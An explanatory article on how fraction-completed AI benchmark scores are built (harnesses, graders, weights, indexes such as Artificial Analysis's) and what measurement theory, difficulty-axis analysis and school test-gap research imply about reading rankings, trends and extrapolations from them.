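# Benchmark scores that count the fraction of tasks completed: what they can and cannot show

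## How a fraction-completed score is built and read

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many AI models to compare the results. A task may be solving a mathematics problem, answering a question in organic chemistry, fixing a software fault or analysing a long document. On many benchmarks, a model's score is a single number, the share of tasks it completed. Companies publish these scores in the reports that accompany new models, and forecasters plot them over time.

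People use fraction-completed scores to conclude that one model is better than another, that AI has passed a milestone, that progress has slowed or jumped, that AI is halfway to some goal, or that models will reach 80% by the end of the year. Which of these conclusions a score can support depends first on how its makers built it.

### From tasks to a number

A benchmark consists of tasks (also called items), a grader that decides whether each attempt succeeded, a harness, a number of attempts per task, and a rule for combining the results. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits a model is given to attempt the tasks.

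FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a fairly simple case. Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model receives one problem, may reason at length and run Python code, and must submit a small program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The model can use at most 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per problem, and once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. Each run of code can last at most 30 seconds. These limits are part of the harness, and a harness with looser limits could raise the same model's score on the same problems.

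Testers can use different harnesses for the same set of tasks. The data company Surge AI published GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks about long professional documents. It sends each document to the model's provider as a raw file. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks but sends extracted text, with page images for models that accept them, and uses a different grader. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* therefore says the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

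Grading is easiest when a machine can check the result. In *How Do You Measure AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Columbia University computer scientist Lydia Chilton gives the example of code, which one can run to see whether it did the right thing. For free-form answers, testers often use another language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can change the score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grader in August, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points.

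The score also depends on how strict the grader is. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, or about thirteen per task. The headline score gives credit only for answers that meet all their criteria, while the secondary score averages the share of criteria met. An answer that meets twelve of its thirteen criteria therefore counts as 0 in the headline score and 92% in the secondary score.

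Language models give different answers on different runs, so testers often repeat each task. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks, three times and averages the results. A model that succeeds at a task in two of the three runs earns two thirds of a point for it. The model would earn the full point if the rule required only one success, and nothing if it required three.

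The last step combines the results. Write *r*ᵢ for the result on task *i*, a number from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ for the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The score is then

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

With *n* tasks of equal weight, every *w*ᵢ is 1/*n* and *S* is the percentage of tasks completed. But the benchmark's makers may instead weight subjects equally, which can change which model scores highest. Suppose a benchmark has eight algebra tasks and two geometry tasks. Model A solves six algebra tasks and no geometry tasks, while Model B solves three algebra tasks and both geometry tasks.

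| | Algebra (8 tasks) | Geometry (2 tasks) | Average over tasks | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 solved (75%) | 0 solved (0%) | 60% | 37.5% |
| Model B | 3 solved (37.5%) | 2 solved (100%) | 50% | 68.75% |

Averaging over tasks gives every task a weight of 1/10. Averaging over subjects gives each algebra task a weight of 1/16 and each geometry task a weight of 1/4, so one geometry task counts as much as four algebra tasks. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things, so someone has to choose between them before reporting a score.

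### Who chooses the tasks

FrontierMath covers only mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its 338 problems, which span most major branches of modern mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 (295 problems) range from undergraduate level to explorations suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 (43 problems) is research-level mathematics. The mathematicians thus chose problems for difficulty and breadth, using their own judgment.

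OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and its models are among those tested on it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50 of those. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, so FrontierMath percentages from before that date are scores on a different version of the test.

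A many-subject exam leaves more of the choice of questions to its contributors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 closed-ended academic questions in over 100 subjects. It was organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions supplied the questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. Each question had to require graduate-level or highly specialised knowledge and be hard to answer with a quick internet search. The balance between subjects such as mathematics and classics depended partly on who entered. The organisers later removed some questions and, according to Scale AI, replaced some of them from a reserve pool.

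The exam now exists in several versions. Artificial Analysis used the 2,158 questions that need no image, then moved to HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Of these, 272 come with an image. A model that cannot accept images receives only the text of those questions, but its score still covers all 1,000.

An index averages scores from several benchmarks. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses nine benchmarks in four categories, and Artificial Analysis chose the benchmarks, categories and weights. The last column below, calculated by simple division, shows how many index points, out of 100, a model gains by fully solving one more task.

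| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office work within long business projects | 15% | 91 | none (a rating) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business software | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Tasks about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
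| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs at the command line | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows at the command line | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions on 42 topics | 10% | 3,000 | 0.003 |
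| General | AA-Omniscience, avoidance of false answers | The same questions | 5% | 3,000 | none (a rate) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert academic questions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

One physics problem in CritPt moves the index as much as 75 factual questions in AA-Omniscience. The index also includes AA-Briefcase, which enters as an Elo rating rather than a share of tasks completed. Elo ratings are used in chess to rank players by the results of their games. Here, the rating comes largely from comparisons between two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis turns it into a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%, and a rating of 2,500 or more becomes 100%.

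Changing the category weights can change a model's total even when its answers stay the same. Raschka's guide to version 5.0 lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The plain average of the four is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis still used different weights: 30% for agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools), 20% for coding, 20% for scientific reasoning and 30% for the general category. Applying those weights to Mistral's four results, with knowledge work in place of agents, gives a total of 28.1, about two points higher.

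### Saturation

Publishers revise their benchmarks mainly because of saturation, which occurs when leading models score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Scale AI says it built Humanity's Last Exam because frontier models had reached or passed human level on MMLU and GPQA, two older sets of academic questions, and high scores on them were no longer a strong signal of progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the field, with models improving faster than the tests meant to measure them.

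The usual remedy is to replace easy tasks with hard ones, which lowers every model's score. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported, though the models themselves had not become worse.

Revisers sometimes choose tasks based on what current models fail. To make the hard subset of CritPt v2, the compilers started with its 70 problems and dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. The new zero point of the scale therefore depends on which models existed when the compilers ran the test.

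### Five conclusions and one objection

None of the makers in these cases drew tasks at random from a defined population, such as every problem that working mathematicians solved in a given year. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Effective Altruism Forum, 6 February 2026), Lizka Vaintrob calls the typical benchmark a "grab-bag" of tasks with a scoring rule attached, and asks what anyone can infer from its score. She cautions that she had not vetted the post carefully and has no real background in benchmarking or statistics.

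Her post sorts the common conclusions by whether a grab-bag score can carry them. Each makes a different demand on the score.

| Conclusion | Typical claim | What the claim needs from the score | Vaintrob's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Model A is better at coding than model B | The order of two scores | Acceptable, if loose |
| Milestone | A model can now do X | Success on particular tasks | Acceptable |
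| Change of pace | Progress is slowing, or has just jumped | Score differences of comparable size | Very unreliable |
| Distance to a goal | AI is more than halfway to superhuman coding | A meaningful zero and end point | Very unreliable |
| Extrapolation | Models will reach 80% by the end of the year, which means… | A trend that continues, and a meaning for 80% | Very unreliable |

Her argument against the last three is based on how the tasks are chosen. Comparing the sizes of scores, or interpreting the shape of a curve, requires scores proportional to the thing being measured. (Measurement theorists distinguish scales that give only an order from scales with equal units.) Whoever assembles a grab-bag decides which tasks go in and how much each one counts, and these choices stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. If many of the tasks are close together in difficulty, a small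 gain in ability at that level will let a model complete many more of them at once. Ten points at one stage may then represent much less progress than ten points at another.

Vaintrob illustrates this with FrontierMath, which she describes as it stood at the end of 2025, with 300 problems in its first three tiers. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor, it has solved 60 more problems. A new training method may have made it far better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may have been similar, all requiring a single skill that the older model lacked. The score is the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved. She argues that this means using the benchmark as a collection of test cases rather than as a measuring instrument.

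Even ranking models by their total scores can mislead. She noticed that one of Google's Gemini 3 models appeared at the time to solve about 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of Tier 4, while another appeared to solve about 60% and 5%. The model with the lower total might be better at mathematics and weaker only in some incidental skill.

She allows one other use of the data, which is to measure lags: how long one group of models takes to reach a score that another group reached earlier, or how quickly the cost of a given score falls. These comparisons hold the score fixed, so its units matter less. The method stops working once both groups near the ceiling.

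Her suspicion is greatest where nobody can state clearly what a benchmark is for, where its tasks are very mixed, and where she can find no principled reason for the selection and grading. She is more relaxed about several other kinds of measure:

- quantities that exist outside the test, such as an agent's profits, the time that people save by working with AI, or the time horizon (how long a task, in human working time, a model can usually complete), which comes from the evaluation organisation METR;
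- scores that belong to an activity itself, such as Elo ratings in a game, though these say less about the abilities that most people care about;
- sets of tasks that somebody has sampled with unusual care, for which her example is GDPval, OpenAI's attempt at a representative selection of knowledge work.

She says she is friends with Ben West, who worked on METR's time horizons, and has complained to him a good deal about the measure. She doubts that adding more benchmarks solves the problem, because most of them are not independent of one another. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to something like three pieces of evidence.

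Some researchers, including those at Epoch AI who produce the Epoch Capabilities Index, think the results of many models on many benchmarks can be used to estimate ability on one common scale. Others care less about units and argue that a trend line that has stayed straight for long enough tends to predict well, whatever its vertical axis measures.

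## What measurement theory says about changes in a score

### Order, distance and zero

Ranking two models requires only the order of their scores, but showing that progress has slowed requires a scale with units of equal size. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out this distinction in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), and his terms are still standard. He classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them.

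On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Mineralogists rank minerals by which one scratches which, with talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. They could renumber diamond as 50 and every comparison would still hold, because the ranking never recorded how much harder diamond is than corundum. An interval scale has equal units. The temperatures 10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F, and the two steps are equal in both versions. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning in either. A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero. Length is one, and "twice as long" holds in metres and feet alike. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as labels.)

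| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What it supports | A claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | More or less | Model A is better at mathematics than Model B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Equal or unequal steps | Progress in mathematics was slower this year than last |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Multiples | Model A is twice as good at mathematics as Model B |

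Describing progress as "halfway" requires equal units and fixed start and end points. An interval scale is enough once those points are set. For example, the midpoint between 10 and 30 °C is the same temperature whether it is calculated in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To say that AI is halfway to superhuman coding, somebody would have to choose both points.

A fraction-completed score measures completed tasks on a ratio scale, since zero means none and sixty solved problems are twice as many as thirty. As a measure of capability, it is ordinal at best. A model may know a good deal of mathematics and still solve none of FrontierMath's research-level problems, or solve all of them and still have a lot to learn. Between those extremes, equal gains in tasks need not be equal gains in capability, and even the order in which models rank can depend on the choice of tasks.

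*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) points out that a weighted average assumes results on different tasks are commensurate, so that success on one can make up for failure on another at the rate set by the weights. The paper argues that any measure of progress has to take task difficulty into account, but it does not conclude that hard tasks should count for more.

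### Three benchmarks, one history

Five hypothetical models are released, one a year. Each has one more unit of capability than the one before, and each solves every task up to its own level and none above it. Three 100-task benchmarks use the same five bands of difficulty, one for each unit of capability, but differ in how many tasks each band contains.

| Year, and hardest band solved | A: tasks in band | A: score | B: tasks in band | B: score | C: tasks in band | C: score |
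|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 5 | 5% | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 50% | 10 | 15% | 20 | 40% |
| 3 | 30 | 80% | 15 | 30% | 20 | 60% |
| 4 | 15 | 95% | 30 | 60% | 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

All three benchmarks rank the five models in the same order, but they show different trends. Progress seems to be slowing on Benchmark A, where the yearly gains are 40, 30, 15 and 5 points, and speeding up on Benchmark B, where they are 10, 15, 30 and 40 points. Benchmark C rises by 20 points every year. A model first reaches 50% in year 2 on A, year 4 on B and year 3 on C. A forecaster in year 3 who adds the latest yearly gain to the current score would predict 110% for the next model on A, 45% on B and 80% on C. The actual scores would be 95%, 60% and 80%.

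The arithmetic behind this is short. Since each model solves everything up to its level, its score is the share of tasks at or below that level. Write *c* for capability, *F*(*c*) for that share, and *f*(*c*) for how densely the tasks lie around level *c*. Then

*S* = *F*(*c*), and over time d*S*/d*t* = *f*(*c*) × d*c*/d*t*

The slope of a score chart is the density of tasks near the model's level multiplied by the rate at which capability grows. The chart shows only this product, so a reader can't work out the growth rate without also knowing the density.

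The makers of a benchmark affect that density whether or not they mean to. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a working paper on how benchmarks lose their value, describes designers as deliberately picking tasks that cover a range of difficulty and have a clear answer that can be verified. Revisions, such as the one that produced CritPt's hard subset, change the density again. If the makers of Benchmark C dropped the two bands that the first two models had mastered, the five scores would become 0, 0, 33, 67 and 100%, turning a steady climb into two years at zero followed by a rapid rise.

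Comparing several benchmarks is a rough way to check whether a jump in a score reflects a jump in capability. A real jump in capability should show up on many benchmarks at about the same date, whereas a cluster of similar tasks produces a jump only on the benchmark that contains it. In the example, the largest gain comes in year 2 on A and in year 5 on B. Lizka Vaintrob has the impression that jumps and plateaus on real grab-bag benchmarks do not generally coincide, which would suggest that they come from the tasks rather than the models, but she says she has not checked this systematically.

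C counts as accurate, and A and B as distorted, only because the example stipulated that capability rises by one unit a year. Someone else could number the same five levels 10, 50, 80, 95 and 100. Every model would still solve the same tasks, but A would now track capability perfectly, progress would be slowing, and C would not show the slowdown. Numbering the levels 5, 15, 30, 60 and 100 would make B the accurate one. Any rising curve is accurate under some numbering of the levels, and the scores give no reason to prefer one numbering over another.

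Even a single benchmark can support opposite conclusions about whether progress is slowing down or speeding up. An order-preserving rescaling changes the numbers but keeps their order. One example is to replace the percentage of tasks completed with the average number of tasks attempted per failure. The models fail 90, 50, 20, 5 and 0% of the tasks on Benchmark A, so the first four fail one task in every 1.1, 2, 5 and 20, and the last never fails. Progress on A slows down every year after the second when measured in percentage points, but speeds up every year when measured in tasks per failure. Someone who wants a model to work through a long list of jobs unsupervised may well care more about tasks per failure.

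The choice of scale matters more for scores near the ceiling than for scores in the middle of the range. A common rescaling replaces a score *p* with its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, a point gained at 95% counts about five times as much as a point gained at 50%, while a point gained at 30% or 70% counts only about a fifth more. The relative sizes of two gains in the middle of the range are therefore similar on both scales. This is a reason to distrust slowdowns above 90% more than slowdowns around 50%, although clusters of tasks can distort comparisons anywhere in the range.

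### Whether capability comes in units at all

Psychometricians, who build and analyse tests of ability, treat scores as measurements of quantities such as intelligence. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), the psychologist Joel Michell argued that his field had adopted an empirical hypothesis, that the attributes it studies are quantities, without testing it.

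Two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. This is an empirical fact about length, and it is why a claim that one rod is twice as long as another can be true or false. Nobody can combine two pupils' abilities in this way, so evidence that ability is a quantity would have to be indirect. One could check, for example, whether the order in which people of varying ability succeed at tasks of varying difficulty fits the pattern that adding two quantities would produce. Michell held Stevens partly responsible for the neglect of such checks, because Stevens had defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Under that definition, any test with a scoring rule counts as measurement, even if nobody has shown that its scores represent a quantity.

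It may be impossible, even in principle, to build an AI benchmark on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Mathematical capability, for example, might have an order, or several partial orders for different kinds of mathematics, but no units. People can still reasonably use a scale without settling its foundations if it predicts things that matter to them. But showing that it does requires evidence from outside the test, which a plot of scores over time does not provide.

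### The score as an average over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put the dependence on task choice into a general form. They place every task on an axis of difficulty *z*, which runs from 0 to 1. Real models do not solve everything up to a level and nothing beyond it, so a model has a success rate *s*(*z*) for each difficulty. Its score on *n* tasks with difficulties *z*₁ to *z*ₙ is

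*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*z*ᵢ) = ∫ *s*(*z*) d*ν*(*z*)

Here *ν* is the benchmark's difficulty distribution, which puts a weight of 1/*n* at the difficulty of each task. The integral is a weighted average of the model's success rates, and the benchmark's makers set the weights by choosing the tasks. In the three-benchmark example, *s*(*z*) is 1 up to the model's level and 0 above it, so the integral is the share of tasks at or below that level.

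The difference between two models' success rates at difficulty *z* is Δ(*z*). The difference in their benchmark scores is *D*(*ν*) = ∫ Δ(*z*) d*ν*(*z*), where *ν* is the distribution of difficulty in the benchmark. Someone who cares about a different mix of tasks, such as those a company's engineers meet in a year, wants *D*(*μ*) = ∫ Δ(*z*) d*μ*(*z*), where *μ* is the target distribution. Sun and colleagues call it measure mismatch when *ν* and *μ* differ.

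They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, *W*(*ν*, *μ*). If each distribution is a heap of sand spread along the axis, *W* is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. With the evenly spread Benchmark C as the target and each band's tasks placed at the band's midpoint, the mismatch is 0.11 for Benchmark A and 0.18 for Benchmark B.

Their theorem on mismatch states that

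|*D*(*ν*) − *D*(*μ*)| ≤ *L* × *W*(*ν*, *μ*)

where *L* is the fastest rate at which Δ changes along the axis. The proof follows the sand: moving a grain by a distance *d* changes its contribution by at most *L* × *d*, and the grains move *W* on average. If *L* is 1, a mismatch of 0.11 can shift the difference between two models by at most 11 percentage points. Two models that differ by more than that on the target mix will therefore come in the same order on the benchmark. If they differ by less, the theorem gives no guarantee either way, and a large mismatch does not prove that a ranking is wrong.

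To account for chance, the version of the theorem for repeated runs adds nearly 9 points to the margin at 95% confidence for a benchmark of 30 tasks with 32 runs each.

Developers often run a benchmark during training to see whether a model is improving, but they can miss an improvement that falls in a coverage gap, a stretch of the axis with no tasks. Let *G* be the length of the longest gap, and suppose that training raises the success rate by at least *a* across a stretch of width *w*. If *w* is no larger than *G*, the whole improvement may fall between two neighbouring tasks. Any statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect the improvement only 5% of the time, the same as if nothing had changed, however often the developers reran the benchmark. If *w* is larger than *G*, at least one task must lie inside the improved stretch, and the chance of detection approaches 100%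 with enough runs.

A flat score may mean that models have stopped improving, or that they are improving across a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no tasks. This weakens the claim that progress has stopped, which might seem to be the one safe claim about pace on an ordinal scale because equal scores stay equal under every order-preserving rescaling.

The gap theorem describes an extreme worst case, in which the improvement stops abruptly at the edges of the gap. If the improvement varies as smoothly as in the mismatch example (*L* = 1), a gain of 50 points in the middle of a gap 0.18 wide means a gain of at least 41 points on the tasks at either side. The promise of detection also depends on the test in the proof, which examines each task separately and reacts to the largest change. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a model that goes from never solving one task to always solving it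 adds only a tenth of a point to its total score, which few readers of a chart would notice.

The remaining theorem deals with the case where nobody has stated a target, which is the usual case for a grab-bag. Suppose that one model's average advantage over another along the axis is *ρ*, but nobody knows at which difficulties the advantage lies. For each candidate target *μ*, find the arrangement of strengths and weaknesses that makes the better model look worst. Sun and colleagues prove that the uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to equal stretches of the axis, has the best worst case:

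max over *μ* of [min over Δ of ∫ Δ(*z*) d*μ*(*z*)] = *ρ*

and that no other distribution achieves it. An uneven benchmark leaves thin places where a model's strengths count for little. Suppose a quarter of the tasks lie in the easier half of the axis and three quarters in the harder half. A model that is 100 points better than its rival throughout the easier half and 60 points worse throughout the harder half is 20 points better on average along the axis. Its score is 20 points lower, because 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 60 = −20.

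### Twenty-five benchmarks on a difficulty axis

Sun and colleagues analysed 25 real benchmarks to see how they compare with an even spread. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and agent tasks. For 21 of them, they ran 12 language models between 4 and 32 times on each task. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They chose one model from each of ten tiers of a public leaderboard, plus one from the top and one from the bottom. For the four agent benchmarks, they took results for 15 to 66 models from an existing evaluation platform.

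They then estimated each task's difficulty with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from the pattern of results. A plain failure rate would not be enough, because it doesn't account for whether the models that failed were strong or weak. Finally, they rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark so that its easiest task was at 0 and its hardest at 1, and compared the result with a uniform spread.

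Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. A selection:

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Mismatch with uniform | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science questions | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics competition | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
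| AIME 2026 | Mathematics competition | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

Benchmark A in the example has a mismatch of 0.11, which would put it in the middle of the real benchmarks, and B, at 0.18, would be at the top of their range. The unevenness in the example is therefore not exaggerated, at least by this measure. Only HumanEval exceeds both thresholds. All the benchmarks with a large mismatch have more than 160 tasks, while six of the eight with a large gap have 50 or fewer.

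Chance explains much of the gap in the small benchmarks. If 30 tasks were scattered at random between the easiest and the hardest, the largest gap would average about 0.14, so AIME 2026's gap is no larger than expected. HumanEval's gap is nearly five times what random scattering of its 164 tasks would produce. Across all the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that the observed gap was a median of 3.85 times the random one, which supports their view that small size does not fully explain the gaps.

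The count of ten is fairly reliable, and the count of eight is less so. Because the difficulty estimates are uncertain, the mismatch figures have a typical standard deviation of about 0.011, rising to between 0.017 and 0.041 for the largest gaps. This uncertainty is enough to move CORE-Bench Hard across the threshold. When the researchers left out one of the 12 models at a time, the new difficulty estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or more on average for every benchmark, so the results don't depend on any single model. The order of difficulty might still change with a different population of models. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warned in their study of video-game benchmarks that such estimates depend on which systems and tasks are in the pool.

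Sun and colleagues also checked how closely the results fit a single order of difficulty, in which better models succeed at harder tasks. For each model, they compared tasks in pairs and counted how often the model did worse on the task that was easier for models overall. This happened in about 6% of cases on ZebraLogic, 25% on GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and 29% on one set of logic problems. The example of five models that each solve every task up to some level of difficulty therefore describes some benchmarks fairly well and others poorly. Where the results don't fit a single order, a single measure of difficulty leaves out something about the tasks, such as the subject or skill involved. The researchers tried statistical models with two and three dimensions on the 15 smaller benchmarks, but most of these did not produce stable estimates, so the number of dimensions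 remains unknown.

It is easier to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty than to make the units of its score equal. Sun and colleagues fill gaps with a procedure they call BenchFill, in which a language model rewrites existing tasks until one has the missing difficulty, and human experts check it. Adding three tasks to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21 to 39%. Sun and colleagues also expanded AIME 2024 from 30 tasks to 50. A model's percentage on the expanded set is a score on a new scale, and adding tasks does not show whether a ten-point difference means the same near the bottom of that scale as near the top.

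### Is a uniform spread neutral?

Sun and colleagues present the uniform target as a default for people who don't know which difficulties matter. They do not claim that it is the best choice in general, and they accept that an uneven benchmark is fine if its unevenness matches what its users want to know. However, "uniform" has no meaning until someone fixes the spacing of the difficulty axis.

If a benchmark's tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty between 0 and 1, its mismatch is zero. Squaring every difficulty value leaves the easiest task at 0, the hardest at 1, and all the tasks in the same order, but half the tasks now lie below 0.25. The mismatch rises to 0.167, which is higher than the figure for 24 of the 25 benchmarks in the study.

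The theorem in favour of uniformity cannot settle which axis to use, because it takes as given which stretches of difficulty are equal. It starts from a model's average advantage *ρ*, which weights equal stretches of the axis equally. On the squared axis, the average is a different number, and the same proof shows that the best target is uniform on that axis.

The axis that Sun and colleagues chose has the advantage of a definite unit, which it would lose if squared. They used the simplest IRT model, in which equal steps of difficulty correspond to equal changes in the log-odds of success, for every model and every task. They also found that this model fitted most of the benchmarks better than a more flexible one, after allowing for the latter's extra complexity. But equal steps in the log-odds of solving test problems need not be equal steps in anything that a user of mathematics or software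 would recognise. The IRT model also assumes that a more able system has a better chance on every task, so it rules out the case in the gap theorem, where an improvement lies wholly inside a gap.

Setting each benchmark's easiest task to 0 and its hardest to 1 has further effects:

- The axes of two benchmarks have different lengths in the underlying units, so a mismatch of 0.10 on a school-level test and one of 0.10 on a competition are not the same amount of unevenness.
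- One extreme task can change the result. Five tasks with estimated difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mismatch of 0.06. If the hardest moves from 4 to 9, the mismatch rises to 0.21 and a gap of 0.67 opens below it.
- The measure can never show a gap at either end. A benchmark that has no tasks hard enough for current models, which is what happens at saturation, can still have a small largest gap.

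Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that spreading tasks more evenly helps. They pruned each of eight mathematics benchmarks to a more even set of tasks, then compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking by average score on the other seven benchmarks. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 after random pruning. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three benchmarks showed no change. The result suggests that removing clusters of similar tasks can make a ranking more representative, but it concerns only order, so it is not evidence that the axis has equal units.

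### The same problem in school tests

Economists and education researchers met this problem long before anyone tested language models. In many studies, they had examined whether the gap in test scores between Black and white children in the United States widens during the first years of school. If the gap opens after children start school, people are more likely to look for causes in the schools. Measuring how much a gap has grown means comparing differences in scores, which requires an interval scale.

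Whether a gap between scores grows or shrinks can depend on the scale. If two pupils score 30 and 40 in kindergarten and 65 and 80 in third grade, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 15. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each score keeps all four in the same order, but the gap then shrinks from 0.12 to 0.09.

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, tested whether rescalings of this kind matter in real data. They used reading scores from two large US surveys, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study and the Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. For each survey, they applied various order-preserving rescalings to the same children's answers and followed the gap from the start of kindergarten to third grade. In the Survey of Youth data, plausible rescalings turned a growing gap into a shrinking one. In the Early Childhood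 data, they greatly reduced the gap's growth in the early school years.

A sceptic can make almost any trend disappear by stretching a scale far enough. Bond and Lang report that if one assumes only the order of the scores, the data allow everything from a small gap that declines after kindergarten to a gap that starts at zero and grows. Useful conclusions therefore require some further assumption about the scale. More troubling, their results changed even among rescalings that a researcher could reasonably have chosen.

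In a follow-up working paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score in each grade with the average amount of education that pupils with that score went on to complete. The units then came from outside the test, and a difference between two scores stood for a difference in later schooling. Test errors give some pupils scores that are too high and others scores that are too low, which draws the averages for different scores together and makes the Black-white gap look too small, so Bond and Lang corrected for them statistically. The gap grew rapidly in the early years before the correction, particularly in reading, but was large and roughly constant after it.

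"Roughly constant" now has a definite meaning, because the units do not depend on which test questions were chosen. An AI benchmark could have units of this kind if somebody tied its scores to an outcome, such as the working time a model saves. The choice of outcome would still matter. A scale based on pupils' later earnings might space the same scores differently from one based on their schooling, so a study that used the earnings scale could find a different trend.

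## How far rankings hold when leaderboards are re-analysed

A ranking does not need equal units, but it can depend on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, on luck, and on the rule that combines the results.

### When a different mix of tasks reverses the order

Suppose Model X solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while Model Y solves 70% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones.

| Tasks in the benchmark | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
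|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy, 40 hard | 54 + 4 = 58 | 42 + 14 = 56 | X by 2 |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 45 + 5 = 50 | 35 + 17.5 = 52.5 | Y by 2.5 |
| 40 easy, 60 hard | 36 + 6 = 42 | 28 + 21 = 49 | Y by 7 |

The models are the same in every row. If *w* is the share of easy tasks, X's lead in percentage points is 20*w* − 25(1 − *w*), or 45*w* − 25. X comes first when *w* is above 5/9, about 56%, and Y comes first below that.

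If Model A does at least as well as Model B on every group of tasks, no reweighting can put B ahead. A's lead is Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the success rates of A and B on group *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the group's weight. Weights cannot be negative, so if no difference *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is negative, the sum can't be either. If B is better on even one group, putting enough weight on that group will put B ahead. A dominates B if it does at least as well on every group and strictly better on at least one.

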